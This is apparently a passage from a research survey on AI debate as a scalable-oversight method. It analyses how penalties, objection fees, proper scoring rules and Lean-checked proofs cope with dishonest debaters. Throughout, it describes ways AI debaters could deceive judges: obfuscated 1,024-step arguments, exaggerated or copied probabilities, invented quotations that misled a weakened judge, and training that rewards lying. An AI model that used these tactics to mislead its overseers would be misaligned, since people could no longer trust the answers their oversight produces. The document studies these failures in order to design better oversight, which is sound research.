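| Charge for objecting | The objector | On objecting, or when the objection fails | Objecting only with a good chance of success |

### Verified quotations

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) tested debates in which software marked verified quotations. Two people who had read a science fiction story argued over a question about it before a judge who had not read it. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation, which the software highlighted in yellow. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. On average, the debaters revealed 3.5% of the story.

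Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of question with AI debaters. A program marked a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only verified quotations. AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% for AI judges who saw only the question and the two answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw only the question and answers.

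Those figures measure the whole debate, so they don't isolate the effect of the marking. A separate comparison, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, tested the quotations more directly. The judge was most accurate when the debaters could only quote, and least accurate when they had to argue without quotations. Any free prose helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

Marking quotations also works only if the judge heeds the marks. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite their instructions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) tells its judge that text in ordinary quotation marks counts as unverified too. Having a program delete any quotation that doesn't match the source would be safer, and would have stopped the critics in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* from misleading a weakened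 judge with invented quotations.

Genuine quotations can also mislead. When human judges were wrong after questioning a single adviser, Khan and colleagues attributed 74% of the errors partly to the judge's failure to extract the key evidence. The adviser had often quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that would have disproved it. In a debate, the opponent can supply the missing passages. However, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes how a debater may still frame accurate evidence so that the judge misinterprets it.

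Other subjects need other kinds of evidence, and the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* mentions links to scientific papers and code that the judge can run. But marking does not help with an obfuscated argument, because the leaves of the two 1,024-step arguments would almost always carry the same marks, even after a few spot checks.

### Charging for each claim

A penalty for each unverified claim has the same weakness. Suppose that winning a debate earns one point and each unverified leaf deducts a thousandth of a point. Either 1,024-step argument would then lose 1.024 points, so neither would be worth making, while halving the penalty would make both worthwhile. In a recursive debate, the proponent states only two claims at each of ten levels, so the total penalty is much smaller, but it is still the same for both arguments. Debaters could also reduce the penalty by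 packing several claims into one sentence, which would make their arguments harder to check.

The closest rule that anyone has tested is a length penalty. In the Google DeepMind experiments, a critic who exceeded the word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess, whether the extra words were padding or careful explanation.

Penalizing unverified claims would also discourage debaters from making claims that the judge has good reason to believe. In the human experiments, advisers working alone quoted about 402 characters per round, while pairs of debaters quoted 362 between them under the same limit. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests that debaters needed less evidence because a claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent cannot refute it. A flat penalty would be the same for those claims as for the leaves of an obfuscated argument.

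### Fining a debater whose claim fails a check

Fining only failed claims seems fairer, because an honest proponent is never fined if the judge makes no mistakes, but the fine must be large to deter lying. Suppose winning with the false 1,024-step argument earns one point and the judge checks one step at random. On average, the liar wins the point in 1,023 of every 1,024 debates and is fined in the other, so lying gains points on average unless the fine exceeds 1,023 points. With ten checks per debate, the fine must exceed about 101 points, and with 100 checks, about nine.

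Debaters would struggle to learn from a large penalty that they rarely receive. With one check per debate, a debater could make the false argument 500 times and still have a 61% chance of never being penalized. Until the first penalty, training would only reinforce lying.

Mistakes by the judge cause more trouble. If the judge is wrong about 1% of leaves, the proponent of the true argument pays the fine in 1.00% of checks. For the false argument, the figure is

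(1/1,024 × 99%) + (1,023/1,024 × 1%) ≈ 1.10%.

With a fine of 1,023 points, the honest proponent would then lose about nine points per debate on average, including the debates they win, so they would do better to say nothing.

A smaller fine can work in principle, because the judge's mistakes also penalize liars. An honest proponent gains on average if the fine is below 99 points, and a liar loses on average if it is above about 90, so a fine of 95 points would deter only the liar. But if the judge's error rate were really 1.1%, honest proponents would also lose on average, and if it were 0.9%, liars would gain. The designers would have to know the error rate for the subject under debate to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

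According to *Checking the Checkers*, a verifier's mistakes weaken the training signal, leaving it proportional to the gap between how often the verifier accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. This judge accepts 99% of true claims and 1% of false ones when checking a single leaf, a gap of 98 percentage points. The gap falls to less than a tenth of a percentage point when the judge makes only one random check of a 1,024-step argument.

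Second opinions would help if judges made their mistakes independently. If two judges had to agree that a leaf was false, the honest proponent would be fined in only 0.01% of checks and the liar in about 0.11%. Any fine between roughly 950 and 10,000 points would then deter only the liar. However, *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of the automatic checkers used in training, cites evidence that the checkers' errors are systematic. If a true leaf contains a technical term that most judges misread, the second judge will probably reject it too. Honest proponents would then learn to avoid true claims that judges tend to misunderstand.

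The original debate proposal suggested that judges impose the maximum penalty on any debater caught lying. The researchers who ran the human debates did not tell judges to do this, because honest debaters also make mistakes. In 8% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. A large penalty would have made such mistakes even more damaging to the side with the right answer.

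### Paying to continue the debate

The best-known fee for objections is the recursion payment, which Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. They introduced it to stop debates from looping. If the rules choose one debater at random to pick the next branch, a dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever they are chosen, and the debate may never reach a leaf that the judge can decide.

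With recursion payments, each debater says at the end of a round whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater loses the points and chooses the next branch. If both will, one of them is picked at random. Each time a debater stalls, they lose points, while a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can accept a few small deductions and expect to win the debate.

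An honest objector facing the false 1,024-step argument has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false leaf. If winning is worth one point, objecting is not worthwhile when the total fee exceeds about a thousandth of a point. Reaching a leaf takes ten rounds, so a fee of a ten-thousandth of a point per round is enough to deter the objector. If neither side will accept the fee, the debate ends with the argument unrefuted, and the judge again accepts arguments by default.

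Lowering the fee doesn't solve this in practice, because a fee that reliably stops spurious objections will stop honest ones as well. If the judge never made a mistake, an objection to a leaf of the true argument would never succeed, so any fee would deter bluffing. A total fee of half a thousandth of a point would still leave the honest objector with a tiny expected profit, although they would lose 1,023 debates out of 1,024. But if the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves, a bluffer wins 1% of the time, and the total fee must be above 1% of the stake to deter them. An honest objector who guesses wins 1.10% of the time, so a fee much above 1.1% deters them too.

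Refunding the fee when an objection succeeds makes almost no difference, because a guessed objection almost never succeeds. Charging for the objection that the whole argument is too complex doesn't help much either. If the judge decides such objections after ten spot checks, honest and dishonest objectors succeed at rates within about one percentage point of each other, and the fee would have to fall inside that gap to deter only the dishonest ones.

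In the human experiments, judges instead lost 0.05 from their score each time they asked for another round, which encouraged them to stop when further debate seemed unlikely to change their minds. They usually stopped early, after 2.7 rounds on average. In a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had stopped after the first round, before either side could answer the other's opening statement. The experiments had no comparison group without the deduction, so it is unclear how many of these errors it caused. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* suggests requiring at least one more round or increasing the reward for a correct verdict.

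### Rewarding critics only for valid objections

A flat fee is the same for good and bad objections. An alternative is to check each objection and reward the critic only if the objection is valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) applies this approach to a model that reads mathematical proofs, lists their flaws and gives each proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

At first, the critic model's reward depended on how close its score was to a mathematician's. It could therefore earn full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof 0, even if the flaws it listed did not exist. Mathematicians then rated the critic's critiques, and the team used these ratings to train a second model to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. The team multiplied the critic's reward by the second model's rating, so a correct score supported by invented flaws earned little or nothing.

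The average rating of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were as accurate as before. The same second model supplied both the reward and these ratings, so part of the increase may reflect critiques that suited that model rather than better mathematics. Still, the critic had no incentive to reject correct proofs, unlike a debater who is rewarded for winning. A commenter on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* similarly argues that when one side proposes an answer and the other criticises it, the critic has no reason to concede without some reward for conceding.

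*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar reward, based on how well a critique agrees with the experts' assessment. It runs the trained critic eight times on each proof and accepts the proof only if all eight runs accept it. This system scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Repetition helps when each run has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. Eight independent runs will find it 94% of the time if each has a 30% chance, but less than 1% of the time if each has a 1 in 1,024 chance.

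*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Stanford, describes a system that completely separates finding possible errors from assessing them. One component looks for possible errors in the whole solution, in its halves and in its quarters. Another examines each proposed error 16 times and estimates how likely it is to be both real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The system rejects the solution if any proposed error scores above a chosen threshold.

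The table compares this with asking the same model, gpt-oss-120b, to vote 16 times on the whole solution. It shows the percentage of invalid solutions each method caught while wrongly rejecting no more than 5% of valid ones.

| Problems | Voting on the whole solution | Checking proposed errors | With a trained checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| University competition (Putnam100) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
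| Research level (FirstProof-Eval) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Checking proposed errors reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts would have to read by an average of 46%, or 57% with the trained checker. Nie and colleagues set the thresholds using valid solutions from the test itself, so results on new problems could be somewhat worse.

The advantage comes from having something specific to check. When the model judged complete research-level solutions, it rated a random invalid solution as more suspect than a random valid one 68% of the time. The equivalent figure for individual proposed errors was 90%.

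An honest critic facing the false 1,024-step argument can only guess which step is wrong, and the checker will correctly dismiss the guess 1,023 times out of 1,024. Training on these rewards would teach the critic to accept the argument even though it knows the conclusion is false.

Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for checks that could prove them wrong, such as an independent test or a small counterexample, rather than for general disagreement. An independent test can refute a conclusion without showing which step is faulty, as a primality test does for the claim that RSA-2048 is prime.

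A critic that has the right answer still has to persuade the judge. The Google DeepMind team trained a critic on fixed solutions, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify the solutions accurately when that was its only task, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing a judge of the right verdict. The team suspected that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent to give useful feedback. A separate checker avoids relying on that judge, but someone has to show that the checker is accurate on questions where people have no answers to compare it with.

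An objection may also be valid without overturning the conclusion. Nie and colleagues used their system, with stronger models, to review 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI and found significant mistakes in all of them. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions were still right after corrections. If a single failed check were enough for a fine, all 11 papers would have been fined. The system therefore requires a judgement of how serious an error is, which may be harder for a layperson than judging whether a particular statement is true.

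### True claims that nobody can verify

Rules that penalise unverified claims tend to treat claims the judge has not yet checked the same as claims that are unverifiable. Each leaf of the true 1,024-step argument is unverified only until the judge checks it, and then it passes. Other true claims would stay unverified however much time the judge had, because the debater has no evidence that would satisfy the checker.

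Human judges chose the wrong answer in 12% of Khan and colleagues' debates about stories. In 26% of those cases, the right answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. For example, a debater who has read the whole story may know that a character is lying without being able to quote a sentence that states it. A claim that nothing in the story contradicts an answer is just as hard to support with quotations, so the honest debater can only challenge the opponent to find a passage that does.

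By this count, answers that were hard to support with quotations contributed to errors in only about 3% of the debates. But these questions were unusually well suited to quotation, because the relevant information was almost always in the story and the researchers had selected questions on which careful readers agreed. Khan and colleagues expect stronger models to have knowledge from their training that they cannot easily cite or verify with any particular tool.

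Suppose a model has learned from millions of medical scans that one kind of faint shadow is harmless, but no published study describes it. An honest debater can only report this judgement, which the judge must discount under the rules. The dishonest debater can quote a real study of a different, dangerous kind of shadow. The judge will probably choose the dishonest answer because it comes with a verified source, and training will teach the model to prefer answers it can support with a citation over answers it has better reason to believe.

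The honest debater could offer the model's record on earlier scans as evidence. This would give the judge a claim to check in place of an unverifiable judgement, but only where doctors later found out what the shadows were, and only if the new scan resembles the old ones.

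## Stating probabilities and scoring them

A debater who cannot prove a claim may still know how likely it is to be true, but cannot say so if the only allowed answers are "true" and "false". Against the false 1,024-step argument, the honest debater must then either affirm every leaf and seem to contradict themselves, or deny one and almost certainly be wrong. If probabilities are allowed, they can state their belief that each leaf has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true.

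Barnes and Christiano added probabilities to their rules in 2020, with both ignorance of facts and logical uncertainty in mind. The factors of RSA-2048 are an example of logical uncertainty. They follow from the number itself, but a debater who can't calculate them can only give probabilities for where they lie. Once debaters state probabilities, the judge needs a new way to decide who did better.

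### Why counting wins rewards exaggeration

Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is the debater whose probability is closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim turns out to be true, which is 98% of the time. Training debaters to win as often as possible would therefore teach them to exaggerate.

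Barnes and Christiano's solution was to train debaters on a proper scoring rule, under which debaters maximise their expected score by stating their real beliefs. They chose the logarithmic rule. A debater who gives a claim probability q scores ln(q) nats if it is true and ln(1 − q) nats if it is false. Scores are zero or negative, and a confident mistake scores far lower than a cautious one.

| The claim turns out to be | How often | Honest score (98%) | Dishonest score (99.99%) | Honest lead |
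|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 98% | −0.0202 | −0.0001 | −0.0201 |
| False | 2% | −3.912 | −9.210 | +5.298 |
| Average | | −0.098 | −0.184 | +0.086 |

The dishonest debater still comes out ahead on 98 claims in 100, but only by 0.02 nats each time. On the other two they lose more than 5 nats. In general, if the real probability is p and the opponent states q, a debater who states p leads on average by

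p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so on average nobody can outscore a debater who states the right probability.

The honest debater's lead takes some time to show. One false claim outweighs 263 true ones, so the first false claim puts the honest debater ahead if it is among the first 264 claims. After 149 claims of this kind, there is a 95% chance that a false one has turned up.

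### A lead of about a thousandth of a nat

The same rule gives the honest debater much less help with the false 1,024-step argument. They give each leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024, or about 99.90%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge checks a random leaf, the honest debater's expected lead is

(1,023/1,024) ln(0.99902/0.9999) + (1/1,024) ln(0.000977/0.0001) ≈ 0.0013 nats.

This is about one sixty-fourth of the lead in the first example. Nearly all of it comes from the rare debates that reach the false leaf, where the honest debater gains about 2.3 nats each time and loses less than a thousandth of a nat in each of the others. The honest debater needs about 4,900 random checks to have a 95% chance of being ahead in total. That is nearly five times as many checks as it takes to read the whole argument once, which would certainly find the false leaf.

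Researchers can spread those checks over many debates, since training depends on the average score, but people still have to make them correctly. As with fines, a judge who misjudges 1% of leaves will reject about 1.10% of them in the false argument and 1.00% in the true one. The rule scores debaters against the judge's verdicts, so the honest debater does best by predicting a 98.90% chance that the judge will accept a leaf. An opponent who says 99.00%, as if the argument were true, trails by only 0.00004 nats.

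Mistakes by the judge also make extreme probabilities dangerous. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a debater who assigns 100% to a leaf that the judge rejects can never recover. The designers could cap stated probabilities at, for example, 99.99%. Or they could use the Brier score, another proper rule, which deducts the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false) and so never deducts more than one point. But under that rule, the honest debater's lead is only the square of the difference between the two debaters' probabilities, which is less than a millionth of a point for the leaves of the 1,024-step argument.

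### Whether a judge can tell 99% from 99.9%

A judge who is unsure about a leaf could give a probability instead of a verdict, and the rule could average the two possible scores, weighted by that probability. For the leaves of the false argument, the debater who said 99.90% scores better if the judge's probability is below 99.96%, and the debater who said 99.99% scores better if it is above.

Few people could estimate their confidence that precisely. A careful judge who never goes above 99% will favour the lower figure on every leaf, by about 0.02 nats. This helps the honest debater against the false argument, but it equally helps a dishonest objector who says 99.90% against the true argument. A judge who reports that each leaf looks correct will favour the higher figure in both cases. The result depends on the judge's habits, not on which argument is true. The honest debaters in the physics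 experiments faced a version of this problem.

Research on human confidence gives little reason to expect such precision from ordinary judges. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, describes a 1977 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein in which people were right only 70% to 85% of the time when they said they were 100% sure. Very small probabilities are even harder to judge. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about research on forecasting, people usually treat them as zero but overestimate them when asked to consider them. In a debate, the objector's job is to ask the judge to consider possible errors. A judge might therefore treat a leaf as certain until the objector mentions a possible error, then give that possibility far too much weight, whether or not the argument contains an error.

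Practised forecasters do better. The psychologist Barbara Mellers told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that geopolitical forecasts become less accurate when forecasters have to use words or a few broad categories instead of exact numbers. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Researchers could recruit or train judges like these. But forecasters eventually find out what happened and can adjust, while a judge ruling on a question nobody can check may never learn which leaves were false.

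### Copying the honest debater's numbers

The dishonest debater can give every leaf the same probability as the honest debater, 1,023/1,024, rather than 99.99%. The two will then tie on every leaf the judge checks. The dishonest debater can still argue for the conclusion, because the probabilities of the separate leaves barely constrain the probability that all of them are true together.

| How the errors are related | Chance that each leaf is true | Chance that all 1,024 are true |
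|---|---|---|
| Exactly one leaf is wrong | 99.9% | 0% |
| Each leaf is right or wrong independently | 99.9% | 37% |
| All the leaves are right or all are wrong | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The honest debater believes the first row. The dishonest debater might defend the second, or make the stronger claim that all the leaves rest on one method and so are either all true or all false. Checking leaves separately to see how often they are true cannot settle the disagreement, however many are checked, because that rate is the same in all three rows.

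A dishonest objector can also use the table against the true argument. They assign each leaf a probability of 1,023/1,024 and claim that exactly one leaf is wrong. The debaters then disagree about how the errors are related, but the rules so far provide no way to state or score that disagreement.

### Making each answer depend on the earlier ones

Barnes and Christiano's conditioning rule applies when one debater writes and answers a series of questions. Both debaters must give the probability that each answer is correct, assuming the earlier answers are correct. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the chance that all the answers are correct.

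In the formal construction, the dishonest debater supports the false statement F with two claims, "A" and "A implies F". Without conditioning, the honest debater gives each claim 50%, and the judge might multiply these and conclude that F has a 25% chance of being proved. Under the rule, the honest debater still gives A 50% but gives "A implies F" 0%, because F is false and so the implication must be false if A is true. The product is 0%, which is the probability they assign to the argument as a whole.

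Splitting both claims again produces four leaves, one of which is false. The honest debater's conditional probabilities for them, in order, are 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 0. They fall because each leaf assumed true reduces the number of places where the error could be. With 1,024 leaves, once k of them are assumed true, the next is true with probability (1,023 − k)/(1,024 − k).

| Leaves already assumed true | Honest debater's probability for the next leaf | Probability if errors are independent |
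|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 512 | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 924 | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,014 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1,022 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1,023 | 0% | 99.9% |

The honest debater no longer seems to contradict themselves by accepting every leaf and rejecting the conclusion the leaves imply. Their opponent can no longer rely on the same numbers, because making the conclusion likely requires giving the last leaf a high probability.

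The table also shows that this does little to help a judge who checks leaves. For the first half of the argument, the two debaters' figures differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the judge read the leaves in order and stopped at the false one, the honest debater would lead by an average of half a nat, but only after the judge had read about 512 leaves.

Going straight to the last leaf, where one debater says 0% and the other 99.9%, would be much quicker, but the judge can't settle that disagreement by checking whether the leaf is true. In 1,023 cases out of 1,024 the error is in another leaf, so the last leaf is true, and scoring the honest debater's 0% against that fact would penalize them severely. The judge has to suppose that the other 1,023 leaves are true and ask whether the last one could be true as well. It could not, because all the leaves together would prove F, and F is false.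 So to win this point, the honest debater has to show that F is false without using the opponent's argument.

Conditional probabilities are sometimes easy to defend. For example, one claim might be that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and a second that it has none above X. The honest debater gives the first claim 50% and the second, given the first, 0%. They can defend the 0% with a primality test, which shows that the number is composite, so if it has no prime factor below X, it must have one above. Conditioning on the first claim lets the honest debater answer a narrow question instead of searching for a factor, and the judge doesn't have to weigh two whole arguments against each other.

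If the honest debater's own case against F takes 1,024 steps, the judge has to check that case first, so the original problem remains. A dishonest objector can also assign the last leaf of the true argument a probability of 0%, on the grounds that the conclusion is false, and checking that leaf won't show that the objection is dishonest.

Even when conditioning works, it doesn't locate the flaw. The zero falls on the last leaf only because the proponent listed that leaf last. If the order were reversed, the zero would fall on the leaf that was originally first. The judge may learn that the leaves cannot all be true, but will know no more than the debaters about which one to reject.

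### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a complete protocol around probabilities, called prover-estimator debate. Alice splits a claim into subclaims, and Bob gives a joint probability distribution over which of them are true. Alice then picks a subclaim and earns a reward proportional to Bob's error, but only if she correctly says whether his probability is too high or too low. If one of q subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false, and Alice can gain very little. An honest Alice needs a stable argument, meaning one with low fractional block sensitivity. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The corrected protocol still rejects true answers that have only unstable arguments. For the true 1,024-step argument, it guarantees an honest Alice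 an average reward of only 1/2,048, although the reward from the last round alone can be as high as 1.

### How well AI systems know their own odds

Scoring rules reward accurate probabilities but don't ensure that debaters can produce them. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 three-round policy debates among ten language models. After each speech, the models privately stated their chance of winning. Their average estimate rose from 73% to 83% over the debate, although only one side can win. By the end, both sides put their chances above 75% in 61.7% of the debates.

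Models that debated copies of themselves also grew more confident, from 64% to 75%. When the instructions said that each side had exactly a 50% chance, their confidence started at 50% but still rose to 57%. This matters for AI debate because the debaters are normally copies of one model. The experiment is limited evidence because these models are well behind current ones and nobody had trained them to bet accurately. They were also predicting a judge's decision rather than estimating whether a step in an argument was correct.

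Training might correct such overconfidence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to teach debating models to give a confidence score with each answer and to consider one another's scores. The reward also depends on whether the answer is correct, so the method needs questions with known answers. The scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, a scale too coarse for the 1,024-step arguments, where both debaters would give every leaf a 10.

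Guan and Hou trained the estimator in prover-estimator debate directly on the Brier score, using reading-comprehension questions. Its calibration, meaning the match between stated probabilities and how often claims were true, did not reliably improve. In a sample debate, the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% at every level even though it was given the passage. The models had one to eight billion parameters and often produced subclaims barely related to the original claim. Guan and Hou did not test deliberately hidden flaws, so their result is stronger evidence about the difficulty of getting such training to work than about obfuscated arguments.

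AI judges have similar problems with probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compares two ways of getting a probability from a model that has to choose the better of two answers: asking it for a number, and reading off the probability it assigns to the word it is about to output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest the second method as one practical source of estimates for debate. The table shows the comparisons, out of 490, in which the judge was at least 80% confident in the first answer.

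| Source of the probability | Average stated probability | How often the first answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the judge for a number | 88% | 76% |
| Reading the output probabilities | 98% | 61% |

Asking works better, but a gap of 12 percentage points is still more than a hundred times the difference between 99.90% and 99.99%. Researchers can correct a consistent bias by adjusting the judge's numbers, for instance by treating 88% as 76%. They would need many questions with known answers to correct numbers near 100%, where errors are rare.

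No adjustment helps if a judge is equally confident about right and wrong answers. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) tests a procedure for deciding when several AI models have debated long enough. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scores the models' current positions from 0 to 1, and the procedure adds up how strongly each score favours correct agreement over incorrect agreement. This total is a running lead in nats, like the honest debater's. On multiple-choice questions, the models reliably reached agreement that the judge scored highly, whether or not they had chosen the right option. The scores therefore provided no evidence of correctness, however many the procedure added up. The judge saw only the models' final positions, and the paper suggests that reading the full debate might help.

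Confidence is somewhat more informative when people judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Across the debates they pooled for this analysis, people were right 61% of the time. When their confidence was at least 85 out of 100, they were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Judgements with confidence of at least 75 were almost as accurate (74%), so differences between high levels of confidence meant little.

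The same study shows that AI judges can abandon a right answer even when they are confident in it. The researchers gave some judges true background beliefs and others false ones, then let them discuss the debate in panels. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority were more confident when they were right (81.5) than when they were wrong (78.7). Yet they abandoned right answers more often (26%) than wrong ones (18%). The pattern reversed when the panels combined different models.

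### Answers that depend on very small probabilities

Some questions are about small probabilities. Suppose a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given year. The honest debater says so, and the dishonest debater says 1 in a million, but both would predict that the dam will survive next year. If they can be scored only on whether dams fail, the honest debater's expected lead is 0.0004 nats a year, and the honest debater would need about 30,000 years of records from similar dams to have a 95% chance of being ahead.

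The honest debater can do much better if the small probability comes from multiplying several larger ones. Suppose the dam fails only if three floodgates jam in the same flood, and both debaters agree that any one gate has a 1 in 100 chance of jamming each year. The dishonest debater treats the gates as independent and multiplies the three figures to get 1 in a million. The honest debater says that debris that jams one gate often jams the others, so each further gate has a 1 in 10 chance of jamming once the ones before it have, and the chance that all three jam is 1 in 10,000.

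Under the conditioning rule, the debaters argue about how likely the second gate is to jam if the first has jammed. The honest debater says 10% and the dishonest one says 1%, so each recorded jam of the first gate gives the honest debater an average advantage of 0.14 nats, about 400 times as much as a year of watching the dam. A judge can also follow the reasoning about debris without imagining a probability of 1 in 10,000.

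This depends on having records of partial failures, or a mechanism the judge can understand. A new technology may have neither. Patterns in its training data might give a model good reason to put the risk of a disaster at 1 in 1,000 when its opponent says 1 in 100,000. If the disaster would cost £10 billion, the expected loss is £10 million on the first figure and £100,000 on the second, which could easily decide whether the project should go ahead. But the project will probably go well on either figure, and if it does, the score will slightly favour the debater who understated the risk.

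## Allowing only arguments that can be checked efficiently

Scoring rules still leave the judge facing arguments that nobody can check. Designers could instead permit only forms of argument that can be checked efficiently. This would exclude many obfuscated arguments, but it would also exclude any true answer that can be supported only by other forms of argument.

### Writing out the whole argument

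One reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 post suggested that, before the debate, both debaters write out a detailed argument in language the judge can understand. Each would read the other's argument and could then quote short passages from it. If the honest debater quoted a sentence and called it unsupported, the dishonest debater would have to produce the sentences that supported it.

Barnes replied that this restriction works and is close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. But it covers only questions whose arguments are short enough to write down. The debate takes as long as the argument, so she said that with realistic computing power, debaters could handle questions in MA instead of PSPACE.

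The rule deals well with the debate about whether RSA-2048 has prime factors. Another reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of the honest side's argument. Under this rule the judge could, because a proof that a primality test works is fairly short. The dishonest debater can no longer just claim that there is no factor below X and none above it. Both claims need written support, such as a division by every prime up to the number's square root, and the dishonest debater can never finish that because there are more than 10^300 such primes.

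The false 1,024-step argument is short enough to write out, so the rule allows it, but someone still has to find the false leaf. A judge would need to read 973 leaves for a 95% chance of finding it, which would take about 16 hours at a minute each.

Barnes and Christiano suggest giving this reading to a checker, an AI model trained to imitate a human judge. If the checker misjudged 1% of leaves, it would reject about 10 leaves of the true argument and about 11 of the false one, almost always including the false leaf. The judge could then read only the rejected leaves. A dishonest debater who doesn't know which leaf is false would still try to exploit the checker's mistakes by filling the argument with the kinds of claims the checker tends to accept.

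Neither side can write out longer arguments. After forty rounds of splitting, an argument has about a trillion leaves, which would take an AI system 35 years to write at a thousand per second. The rule therefore excludes true arguments of that size as well as false ones.

### Proofs that a computer checks

If the argument is a formal proof, a computer can check it in place of a person. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. Its checker accepts a theorem only if every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and the debate's rules can forbid the proof's author from adding assumptions.

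The false 1,024-step argument fails this test no matter how well its flaw is hidden. The dishonest debater built it from statements that might or might not be true, so they cannot prove most of the leaves, and nobody can prove the false leaf. The true argument passes if the honest debater can prove every leaf formally, and the judge doesn't have to read any of the leaves.

Length is hardly an obstacle to checking a formal proof any more. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages and took months to check.

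The judge still has to decide whether the theorem the computer checked is the one under debate. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives a small example. Suppose the claim is that every prime above 2 is odd. An author could write a formal theorem that applies only to primes equal to 4. No such prime exists, so Lean accepts the theorem, but that doesn't show the claim is true.

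An honest debater can sometimes expose this trick mechanically. Suppose the dishonest debater has proved "if H, then C", where H is a condition that never holds, and the honest debater has a formal proof that C is false. Together, the two proofs show that H is impossible, and a computer can confirm this. A theorem that is true but weaker than the claim is harder to spot, because the reader has to know the subject.

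The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows what such a reader has to look for. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some setting of n on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with n. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis by finding faster algorithms, and both companies published Lean proofs.

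The blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), from Computational Complexity, points out that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slightly weaker time bound than its paper. The news site Novaknown, in *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), gives the two bounds. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, they are:

- in the paper, 2 to the power n log log n / √(log n)
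- in the Lean proof, 2 to the power n (log log n)² / √(log n).

Both exponents grow more slowly than n, so either bound refutes the hypothesis. But in a debate about the algorithm's speed, a debater who cited the Lean proof for the sharper bound would be claiming more than the proof establishes.

Both companies' Lean proofs also measured time on a theoretical machine, while their papers described an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, who was independently replicating the results, noticed this gap on the day of the announcement and 11 days later reported checks that closed it. Toledo wrote that whether the Lean definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". Anthropic had AI models compare its Lean proof with its paper, and kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it.

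A short statement is much easier to debate than a long proof, because an honest debater who knows the textbook definition can point to the line that differs from it, and a dishonest debater has few places to hide an error. But a judge without training in the subject may still have trouble deciding who is right about that line.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system may change the meaning of a written proof when translating it into Lean. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. For a debate, though, a mismatch between the two proofs matters less than a mismatch between the written and formal theorems, because a valid formal proof of the right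 theorem settles the question even if it differs from the written proof.

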